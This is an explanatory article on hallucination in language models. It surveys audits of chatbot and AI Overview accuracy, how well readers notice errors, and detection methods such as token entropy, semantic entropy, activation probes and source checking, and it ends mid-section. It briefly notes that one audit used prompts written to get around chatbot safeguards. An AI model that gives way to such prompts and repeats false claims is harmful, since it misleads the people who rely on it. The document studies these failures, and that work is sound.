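# Flagging Unreliable AI Output: Warnings, Highlighting and Human Review

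## What does it mean to flag unreliable AI output, and why do readers need it?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries on search pages, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text is hallucination, meaning plausible statements that are false or that their sources do not support. Flagging an answer means marking it, or a passage in it, as possibly unreliable. Organisations use flags alongside human review, in which a person checks a draft before release, and general warnings, which are notices on every answer that the system can make mistakes. "Untrusted" output here means output that nobody has checked, whether or not an attacker is involved.

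Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above the search results. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview contained an instruction to keep the child awake, but that instruction appeared in none of the web pages it cited.

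A human reviewer with the cited pages open would have seen that the instruction wasn't in them. But Google's system writes overviews at the moment of the search, for some 2.5 billion monthly users, and nobody can read them all first. Flagging the sentence was feasible, though. Agnoli and colleagues ran a program called HallOumi, which compares each statement with the pages cited for it, and it classed this statement as unsupported, as did the human coders. If the search page had displayed that result, the parent would have seen a mark on the one instruction that needed checking. A general warning beside the overview would have been accurate but much less useful, because it would have applied equally to the supported sentences and left the parent to guess which one to doubt.

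*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) sorts safeguards against unreliable AI output by when they take effect. Review can improve the text before readers see it. Flags and warnings leave the text unchanged and are meant to change how readers use it, so their value depends on how many errors readers would have noticed without them.

### Why errors are hard to see

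Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Two answers from a medical benchmark show how hard this makes it to tell them apart. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave language models the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue treatment with nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead, with preventive medication, a slower infusion and a check of her vital signs every 15 minutes.

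Both answers gave an assessment and then a plan, in competent clinical language. The worse one even included counselling the patient about the high risk of a second, more serious reaction. The guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe, but a reader who does not already know that will find little in the wording to show which answer is worse.

Omissions are harder still. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted: the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A plan with a missing test reads just like a complete plan. This also limits what highlighting can do, since a system can colour a doubtful sentence but has no words to colour where the sentence is absent. (It could attach a flag to the whole answer, if it had some way of telling that the answer was incomplete.)

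Readers are also usually trying to get something done, such as claiming a refund through an airline's chatbot, rather than testing the AI. Research on ordinary conversation, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, has found that people seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

### How often current systems err

No single error rate covers all of this, because studies count different things. The medical figures are the most carefully defined. For each of 100 cases, based on questions doctors sent to specialists, NOHARM's physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe. In the mid-2026 version, Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% if nothing were done for the patient.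 Tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest rates.

Some of the models tested were older, so the top of that range may not apply to current flagship models. Wu and colleagues also caution that the rates are scores on a selected set of cases, not estimates of how many patients come to harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the July 2026 comparison included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Doximity Ask, a commercial tool for doctors, came first. The head of a rival company, OpenEvidence, disputed Doximity's score and objected to giving an AI system a re-test.

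*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a test that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran in mid-July 2026. They asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and otherwise repeated it or gave a muddled answer. The AI summaries on search engines did worse as a group, though Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed on most.

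The one-in-four failure rate came from hard questions. Half of them assumed the false event had happened, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Google's spokesperson called such queries rare, which is a fair objection to treating the result as a failure rate for everyday use. The same caution applies to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which reported that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's method includes prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

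Axios also gives a reason for the rate's rise from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In 2024 most chatbots declined news questions they could not answer, and a refusal is not a false statement. Answering more questions makes a chatbot more useful but also leaves readers with more to check.

In October 2025 the EBU (2025), the alliance of European public broadcasters, published an older audit in which journalists rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and at least one significant issue in 45%. The accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, and the count includes missing or wrong attributions as well as false statements. Because this measure is broader than NPR's, the difference between 45% and NPR's one in four is not a reliable measure of any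 improvement in chatbots.

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews show how much the method matters. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1% and did not address 7.0%. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that on health questions the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations, leaving about 43% unsupported. The audits used different questions, units and checking programs, and it is not clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

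An unsupported statement may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the accuracy of an overview and how well its sources supported it. They measured danger more directly with questions for which physicians had identified in advance a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. The overview contained such a claim for 22.2% of those questions.

Across these figures, errors are frequent enough to matter, but most answers in most settings are good enough to encourage trust. Wu and colleagues note that high accuracy can itself make the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

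### How well readers notice on their own

To measure this, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answer general questions correctly, then write a slightly false and a badly false version of each answer. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. In the correct version, the gum passes through the digestive system. The slightly false version began with the same sentence, then added that gum can "often form a blockage in the intestines". In the badly false version, the gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

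Of the 560 participants, 191 rated the answers without any search results to help them, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Correct answers averaged 3.98, slightly false ones 3.66, and absurdly false ones 3.01, about the midpoint of the scale. People did rate false answers lower than correct ones, but the difference for slightly false answers was only about a third of a point.

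Participants were only a little less confident when judging slightly false answers than when judging correct ones, rating their certainty at 3.53 out of 5 compared with 3.91. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more confident throughout. They did better on the badly false answers, where the mistake was easier to see, but no better on the slightly false ones.

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and errors that a researcher requests may be easier or harder to spot than ones that arise naturally. The design also probably makes readers look better at spotting errors than they usually are, because Nahar and colleagues told participants to rate accuracy, which prompted them to doubt the text. Ordinary users don't get that prompt, so the gap is likely to be smaller outside an experiment.

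### Skepticism, verification and reliance

A reader can go wrong at several points before acting on a false answer, and a safeguard that helps at one point may not help at another. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision.

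It is tempting to picture these as a chain in which doubt leads to a check and the check settles the decision. The chain can break anywhere:

- **Skepticism without verification.** Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who planted plausible misinformation in a model's responses and logged how 77 people worked with them. Some of the participants who relied too heavily on the model hesitated over the false material and then accepted it anyway.
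- **Verification without a change in reliance.** The parent from the opening example opens one cited page, finds sensible advice about head injuries, sees nothing against keeping the child awake, and follows the instruction. The parent has checked, and the check has missed the problem.
- **Reliance without skepticism or verification.** A parent in a hurry reads the instruction and follows it.

A person can also reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it, because they dislike AI in general or feel vaguely uneasy. In a study that records only the final decision, that person looks the same as someone who checked the answer and found the error.

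Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. When a warning fails to change decisions, measuring reliance alone doesn't show whether people ignored the warning or took it seriously but had no good way to check the output.

Readers may doubt an answer because something in it looks wrong, such as a contradiction or a clash with what they already know. They may also know that certain kinds of content, such as legal citations or drug doses, are error-prone, and check them however good they look. Fluent text makes readers less likely to notice that something looks wrong, which is one reason to add a visible mark separate from the text itself.

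Readers may not check AI output even when they can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the same site.

### When following an answer is the right choice

Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the model was right. Crossing the two gives four outcomes:

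| | User follows the answer | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (a justified rejection) |

Relying too little on AI can also lead to worse decisions, though overreliance gets most of the attention. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. If they had included every recommendation it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and what the model produced on its own in those conversations.

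The table also shows why reduced trust in a model is a poor measure of a warning's success. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a reader follows all of them. The reader overrelies 20 times and handles 80 answers appropriately. Now suppose a warning makes the reader follow only 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 20 cases to 14, but the reader also rejects 24 correct answers, so the number handled appropriately drops to 62 (56 correct answers followed and 6 wrong ones rejected).

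A reader with a good set of flags might instead reject 15 of the wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones. That reader handles 90 of the 100 answers appropriately and still follows 80. This reader has better discernment, meaning a larger gap between how much they believe correct answers and how much they believe incorrect ones. In the swallowed-gum experiment, the gap for unaided readers was 0.32 points for slightly false answers and 0.97 for badly false ones. A flag is useful if it widens that gap. Lowering belief in all answers equally does not widen it, and in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

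### Flags, AI labels and buried caveats

A label stating that AI produced a text differs from a reliability flag because it identifies only where the text came from. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people know when they are dealing with AI and that AI-generated content be identifiable. Such a label is equally accurate on a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so it cannot help a reader choose between them, and a false statement by a human author would carry no label. An AI label may still affect how much people believe what they read. Blanchard and colleagues write that whether it makes readers more or less skeptical is an open empirical question, and they observe that the company posting a disclaimer often also advertises the system as reliable.

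A caveat inside an answer can count as a flag, since it concerns that particular answer, but its position matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The response attributed the report to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and gave the details. It noted that no official confirmation had been found, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, and NPR did not count it as a successful debunk. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they do much for a reader who has to scroll through repeated disinformation to reach them.

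## How does a system decide what to flag?

Most detectors score how doubtful each passage is and flag those that score above a threshold. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics to 1901, two years too early. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the wrong date.

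Scores that track falsehood are hard to produce. Developers derive them from token probabilities, a confidence figure the model generates when prompted, agreement between repeated answers, the model's internal activations, or a comparison with outside sources. All except the last measure some form of uncertainty in the model, but models also make errors without any measurable uncertainty.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and AUROC

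Suppose a detector scores ten statements. Four are false, with scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. Six are true, with scores of 0.65, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Sensitivity is the share of false statements that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Flag scores at or above | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
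|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more true statements. No threshold completely separates true statements from false ones, because the true statement at 0.65 scores higher than two of the false ones.

Researchers usually summarise a detector with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen true one. In the example there are 24 pairs of a false and a true statement, and the false one scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing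 scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that true statements tend to get higher doubt scores than false ones.

AUROC allows a comparison of detectors before anyone has picked a threshold, but a reader only ever sees the flags at one threshold, and those can look much less impressive. One of the better detectors, from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had an AUROC of 0.90 on long factual answers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 72% of the invented names, dates and citations. (The predictive value of its flags, meaning the share that are correct, also depends on how common errors are.)

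### Token probability

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next and then selecting one. The probabilities exist anyway, so a score based on them costs almost nothing. For a highlighting experiment, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, removed punctuation, averaged the log-probabilities of the pieces of each word, and subtracted the resulting probability from one:

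word score = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's tokens)

Say the model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. The natural logs are −0.69, −0.11 and −0.05, which average −0.28. That corresponds to a probability of 0.75, so the word scores 0.25. Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have more pieces. The interface in the experiment shaded words a darker red as their scores rose, and users could move the threshold.

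This score doesn't distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about wording. A model answering a question about the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "France's". It splits the probability among these openings, even if they all lead to the same answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that token-level methods give "physicist" in the Curie sentence a moderate score, although it is correct, because it was a less predictable continuation.

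Very short answers leave less room for variation in wording. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore looked only at the first content token of a short factual answer, where the model commits to a name or a place. They computed the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at that position. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820. Measuring agreement in meaning across ten extra samples reached 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation for generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and Gabriel and Wang describe the methods as matching.

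Results this good depend on the answers being short. Obeso and colleagues tested token entropy on several kinds of text from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.938 on short TriviaQA answers but 0.665 on long answers to medical questions from HealthBench. Gabriel and Wang got only 0.794 from the same model on TriviaQA, using a related score but different test questions and labels. AUROC figures from different papers are therefore poor evidence about which method is better.

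Flagging text by token probability misses any falsehood to which the model assigns high probability, as Gabriel and Wang state. Outside developers also can't use this method with commercial models whose providers don't release the probabilities.

### Confidence the model states when asked

Asking the model for a number avoids the access problem. The prompt asks for an answer and a figure from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right, and software flags answers below a cut-off. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot. A single figure for a whole answer doesn't show where an error is, but the prompt can ask for a figure for each claim. Villavicencio and colleagues did this in another version of their interface, with separate figures for the central claim and for each argument for or against it.

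The accuracy of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their results on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful arithmetic, while others were close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The paper used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875.

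Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, did worst, at 0.367.

To flag errors usefully, a system needs a model's stated confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which AUROC measures. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee this, because the score also improves when the model knows more answers. Neither does good calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

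Here the evidence conflicts. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* is the most favourable:

 in that 2026 paper, GPT-5's stated confidence on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.919. But GPT-5 got 94.4% of the 108 questions right, so the figure rests on about six wrong answers. GPT-5 nano made about 31 errors and had an AUROC of 0.644. On questions about data tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports 0.812 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of five models that did much better than chance. The others stated an average confidence of 95% to 99%, which leaves a threshold little to work with. And in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models judging an author's age, the stated figure carried no useful information about correctness for five of them.

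*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of models' inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that produce the confidence figure and respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. If this holds generally, a model may contain information about its own errors that its stated confidence does not reflect.

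### Agreement across repeated samples

A system can also look for uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

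Their method, semantic entropy, compares meanings instead of words. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with only the random seed changing.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
3. Software computes the entropy over the groups.

In the version that needs only the text of the answers, the formula is

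SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the samples in group c. The full version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein. The three groups contribute 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.25, 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32 and 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, for a total of about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The total would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 (1 × ln 1) if they all had the same meaning. At 0 the system raises no flag, even if all ten answers are wrong.

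The method scores each question rather than each answer, so if the threshold is below 0.80, a reader who happens to receive the correct G12C answer also sees a flag. Mistakes in sorting answers by meaning cause further false alarms. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the year in some samples and the exact date in others, and the method counted these as different meanings.

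Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. More recent results range widely:

- *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports 0.892 on TriviaQA for the small model Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.691 for Llama-3.2-3B. For the Llama model, simply counting word sequences that the samples shared did better, at 0.836. With 200 questions per model, the margins of error overlap too much to rank the methods.
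- Obeso and colleagues measured 0.910 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.654 on the medical answers.
- In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached only 0.595 on a mixed benchmark. A detector that used it as one of 31 features reached 0.825.

Long answers are harder to assess, partly because a model asked for the same biography again may include different facts, which looks like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting the text into claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to every question. This multiplies the amount of computation, which is already high. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer samples for the same performance, but it still requires several generations per question.

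Combining agreement with stated confidence reduces the number of samples needed even further. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that write out long reasoning before answering, on 17 tasks. They took the average of two numbers, the share of samples that gave the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those samples. With only two samples, this combination reached an AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in science and engineering, and 0.749 in the humanities. Neither signal alone did as well, even with eight samples. The combination did worse in some individual subjects, such as law, where it reached only 0.654 with two samples and 0.681 with eight.

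### Errors that a model repeats

Models repeat the same wrong answer across samples often enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Comparing samples therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

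Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores partly follow from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero and correct answers sometimes vary. But token probability also did poorly on these errors, at 0.46 to 0.63, so the problem isn't limited to methods that compare sampled answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause, though they did not test this.

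A related gap appears in long answers, where the text after an invented detail builds on it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The measurements come from Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that a highlighter based on semantic entropy could mark the start of an invented story and leave most of the rest unmarked.

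Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, looked for a sign of error other than disagreement. They hypothesise that a model learns a robust fact from many contexts, whereas a stubborn error comes from brittle memorisation of a few. To tell the two apart, they add a little random noise to the numerical form of the question and measure how much this changes the gradient, which a training program would use to adjust the model's weights. A large change suggests that the answer comes from brittle memorisation.

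This method had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 on questions that two Llama models answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. It outperformed every other method in all six comparisons, though by only about 0.01 or less in two of them. It needs full access to the model and extra computation for the gradients. It may also flag true but obscure facts, since a model may have memorised those from few examples too. Liew and colleagues consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses, but it would flag the statements that readers are least able to check from memory.

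### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and outputs a doubt score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The model already computes the activations as it writes, so a probe can flag text almost as soon as it appears.

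The training data is the most expensive part. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label each item as supported or not. During use, each item gets the highest score of any of its tokens, so a phrase like "born in 2002" can score high even if only the last digits are wrong.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on LongFact, a collection of prompts for long factual answers. A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On medical answers absent from the training data, the stronger probe reached 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.60. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so a company could in principle run one open model to monitor another's output.

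Obeso and colleagues let the probe stop an answer and replace it with an admission that the model doesn't know. Even at usable thresholds, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they judge the probes not reliable enough for production. Because the probes focus on individual items such as names and dates, they can also miss a sentence that falsely connects a real person with a real event.

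SpanUQ, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, finds the boundaries of each claim-like passage in an answer and scores the passage as a whole, adding under 3% to the time the model takes. To train it, they compared each passage with 20 other samples from the same model. The target score was the number of samples that contradicted the passage, divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. If 12 samples support a passage, 5 contradict it and 3 don't mention it, the target is 5/17, or 0.29. SpanUQ learns to predict this score from one answer, so it doesn't need the extra samples once it is trained.

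Across five models, SpanUQ had AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.944. Those figures measure how well it predicts disagreement between samples, not falsehood, so Zhang and colleagues also had people judge 2,000 passages as correct or incorrect. The results for Qwen3-14B can be used to compare several signals on the same text. SelfCheckGPT in the table is a 2023 method that looks for contradictions between an answer and ten other samples.

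| Signal | AUROC, with sample disagreement as the standard | Error rate after removing the most doubtful 20%, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 18.6% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |

SelfCheckGPT does far better than token entropy when the standard is disagreement, as expected of a method that measures disagreement. When people judge what is false, it does slightly worse than token entropy. It also gives every passage in an answer the same score, as stated confidence does here, so neither can single out a false passage. SpanUQ stays ahead on both standards, but its results are less impressive when people judge what is false. Of every 1,000 passages, 186 were false, and removing the 200 that SpanUQ rated most doubtful left 84 false ones. That is a sensitivity of about 55%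 with a false-alarm rate of about 12%.

The errors a probe can catch depend heavily on its labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are "blind by construction" to false statements that recur in every sample. Labels from a web search, like those of Obeso and colleagues, avoid this problem because a repeated error still conflicts with the sources. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that probes trained on correctness were weaker on repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. Some repeated errors apparently resemble knowledge in the model's activations as well as in its answers.

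A probe may also flag an error in an intermediate step that doesn't make the final answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected planted errors in a model's working with an AUROC above 0.98, but were at or near chance in predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

Which of these methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Providers of closed commercial models can run probes on their own systems, but their customers can run probes only by passing the finished text through an open model.

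### Checking against sources

Source checking tests whether evidence supports the text, regardless of how confidently the model wrote it. A program splits the answer into claims, retrieves relevant passages for each, and uses a language model to compare them with the claim. According to *HalluScan* (2026), the model usually judges whether the evidence implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For readers, these results translate to "supported", "contradicted" and "not found".

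The AI Overview's instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head would be labelled "not found". A system has to decide whether to flag claims with that label. Flagging them catches made-up claims but also marks true ones that the retrieved pages don't cover. If the system doesn't flag them, it misses any made-up claim that the pages don't contradict.

When Obeso and colleagues labelled their training data, they counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated. To test this labelling, they paraphrased 100 Wikipedia passages, inserted known factual errors, and ran their web-search checker on the result. It caught 729 of 904 errors, a sensitivity of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. The checker gives verdicts instead of scores, so there is no AUROC. In a separate check, a person independently searched the web and agreed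 with the checker's labels in 84% of 50 cases.

The test probably favoured the checker, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to find online. Searches turn up less about recent events, private documents or specialised practice. The checker also depends on accurate sources. Comparing a claim with its cited page can reveal a mismatch, but a false claim will pass if the page contains the same error.

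The main obstacle to using the checker is the amount of computation it needs. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and several calls to a language model. They therefore used the checker to train a fast probe and did not propose running it on every answer.

#### A second model as critic

A system can use fewer resources by skipping the search and having a model criticise the text from what it learned in training. Having the model that wrote the text do this doesn't help much. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B judge its own claims as true or false, it favoured "true" for 93.8% of them, and its AUROC was 0.526, where 0.5 is chance level.

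Checking an answer with a different model is more promising than asking the same model again, because models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

One method passes each answer through a second model and trains a probe on that model's activations as well. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, while adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.845. The largest gains came from a bigger model in a different family. The best result on self-consistent errors was 0.933, for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA with the Llama 70B model as the second model.

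This evidence is about reading a second model's activations, and a critic that writes out its objections might do better or worse. Either method can fail when the critic and the model it checks have learned the same misconception. A small critic may also lack the knowledge to check a large model, which Obeso and colleagues suggest is why their probes did worse on text from larger models.

### Choosing what to check

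The signals that take little compute are weak and source checking is slow, so an obvious design uses the signals to choose what to check. Gabriel and Wang propose that low first-token confidence should trigger a search or a human review, and Zhang and colleagues suggest retrieving sources only for passages that SpanUQ scores as doubtful. This would greatly reduce the amount of checking, and it should miss few of the errors for which the model shows uncertainty.

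Checking only the passages with high doubt scores against sources saves work, but errors that a model repeats get low scores, so they never reach the check that could have caught them. A system can reduce this risk by also checking error-prone kinds of claims regardless of their score, and by checking a random sample of unflagged passages to estimate how many errors the scores miss.

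## How much can an imperfect flag tell a reader?

A flag raises the probability that a claim is false, but the resulting probability depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 40 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Of the 135 flagged claims, 40 are false, so the predictive value is about 30%.

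Most of the flags are false alarms, even though this detector is slightly better than the probe from Obeso and colleagues. The flags are still informative, because a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be false as a claim picked at random (30% compared with 5%). Of the 865 unflagged claims, 10 (1.2%) are false.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

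predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of all claims that are false. The calculation is easier with odds. In the example, the odds that a claim is false start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies the starting odds by s/f, which is 8, giving 8 to 19, or 8 chances in 27. The absence of a flag multiplies the starting odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.22.

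### The same detector on a more accurate model

Now suppose a better model makes only 10 false claims in 1,000. The detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 true claims, so only 8 of its 107 flags are correct. The predictive value has dropped to about 7%, although the detector works as well as before. The number of flags falls only from 135 to 107, because most of them were already false alarms and a better model doesn't reduce those.

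To restore the predictive value to 30% without losing sensitivity, developers would have to cut the false alarms from 99 to about 19, a rate of 1.9%. They would need a better detector, not just a higher threshold. The errors left in a better model may also be harder to catch, if more of them are the self-consistent kind that Tan and colleagues studied.

Flags are more often correct on questions where the model makes more errors. If one claim in four is false, which is roughly the failure rate of chatbots on NPR's propaganda questions, the same detector's flags are correct 73% of the time. But the red shading looks the same on easy and hard questions, so readers can't tell that it is much stronger evidence of an error on the hard ones.

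### When a flag is worth checking

Whether 30%, or even 7%, is enough to justify a check depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the cost of acting on it if it is, and C the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected cost is p × L. If a check always finds the error, checking costs C and removes that risk, so it is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

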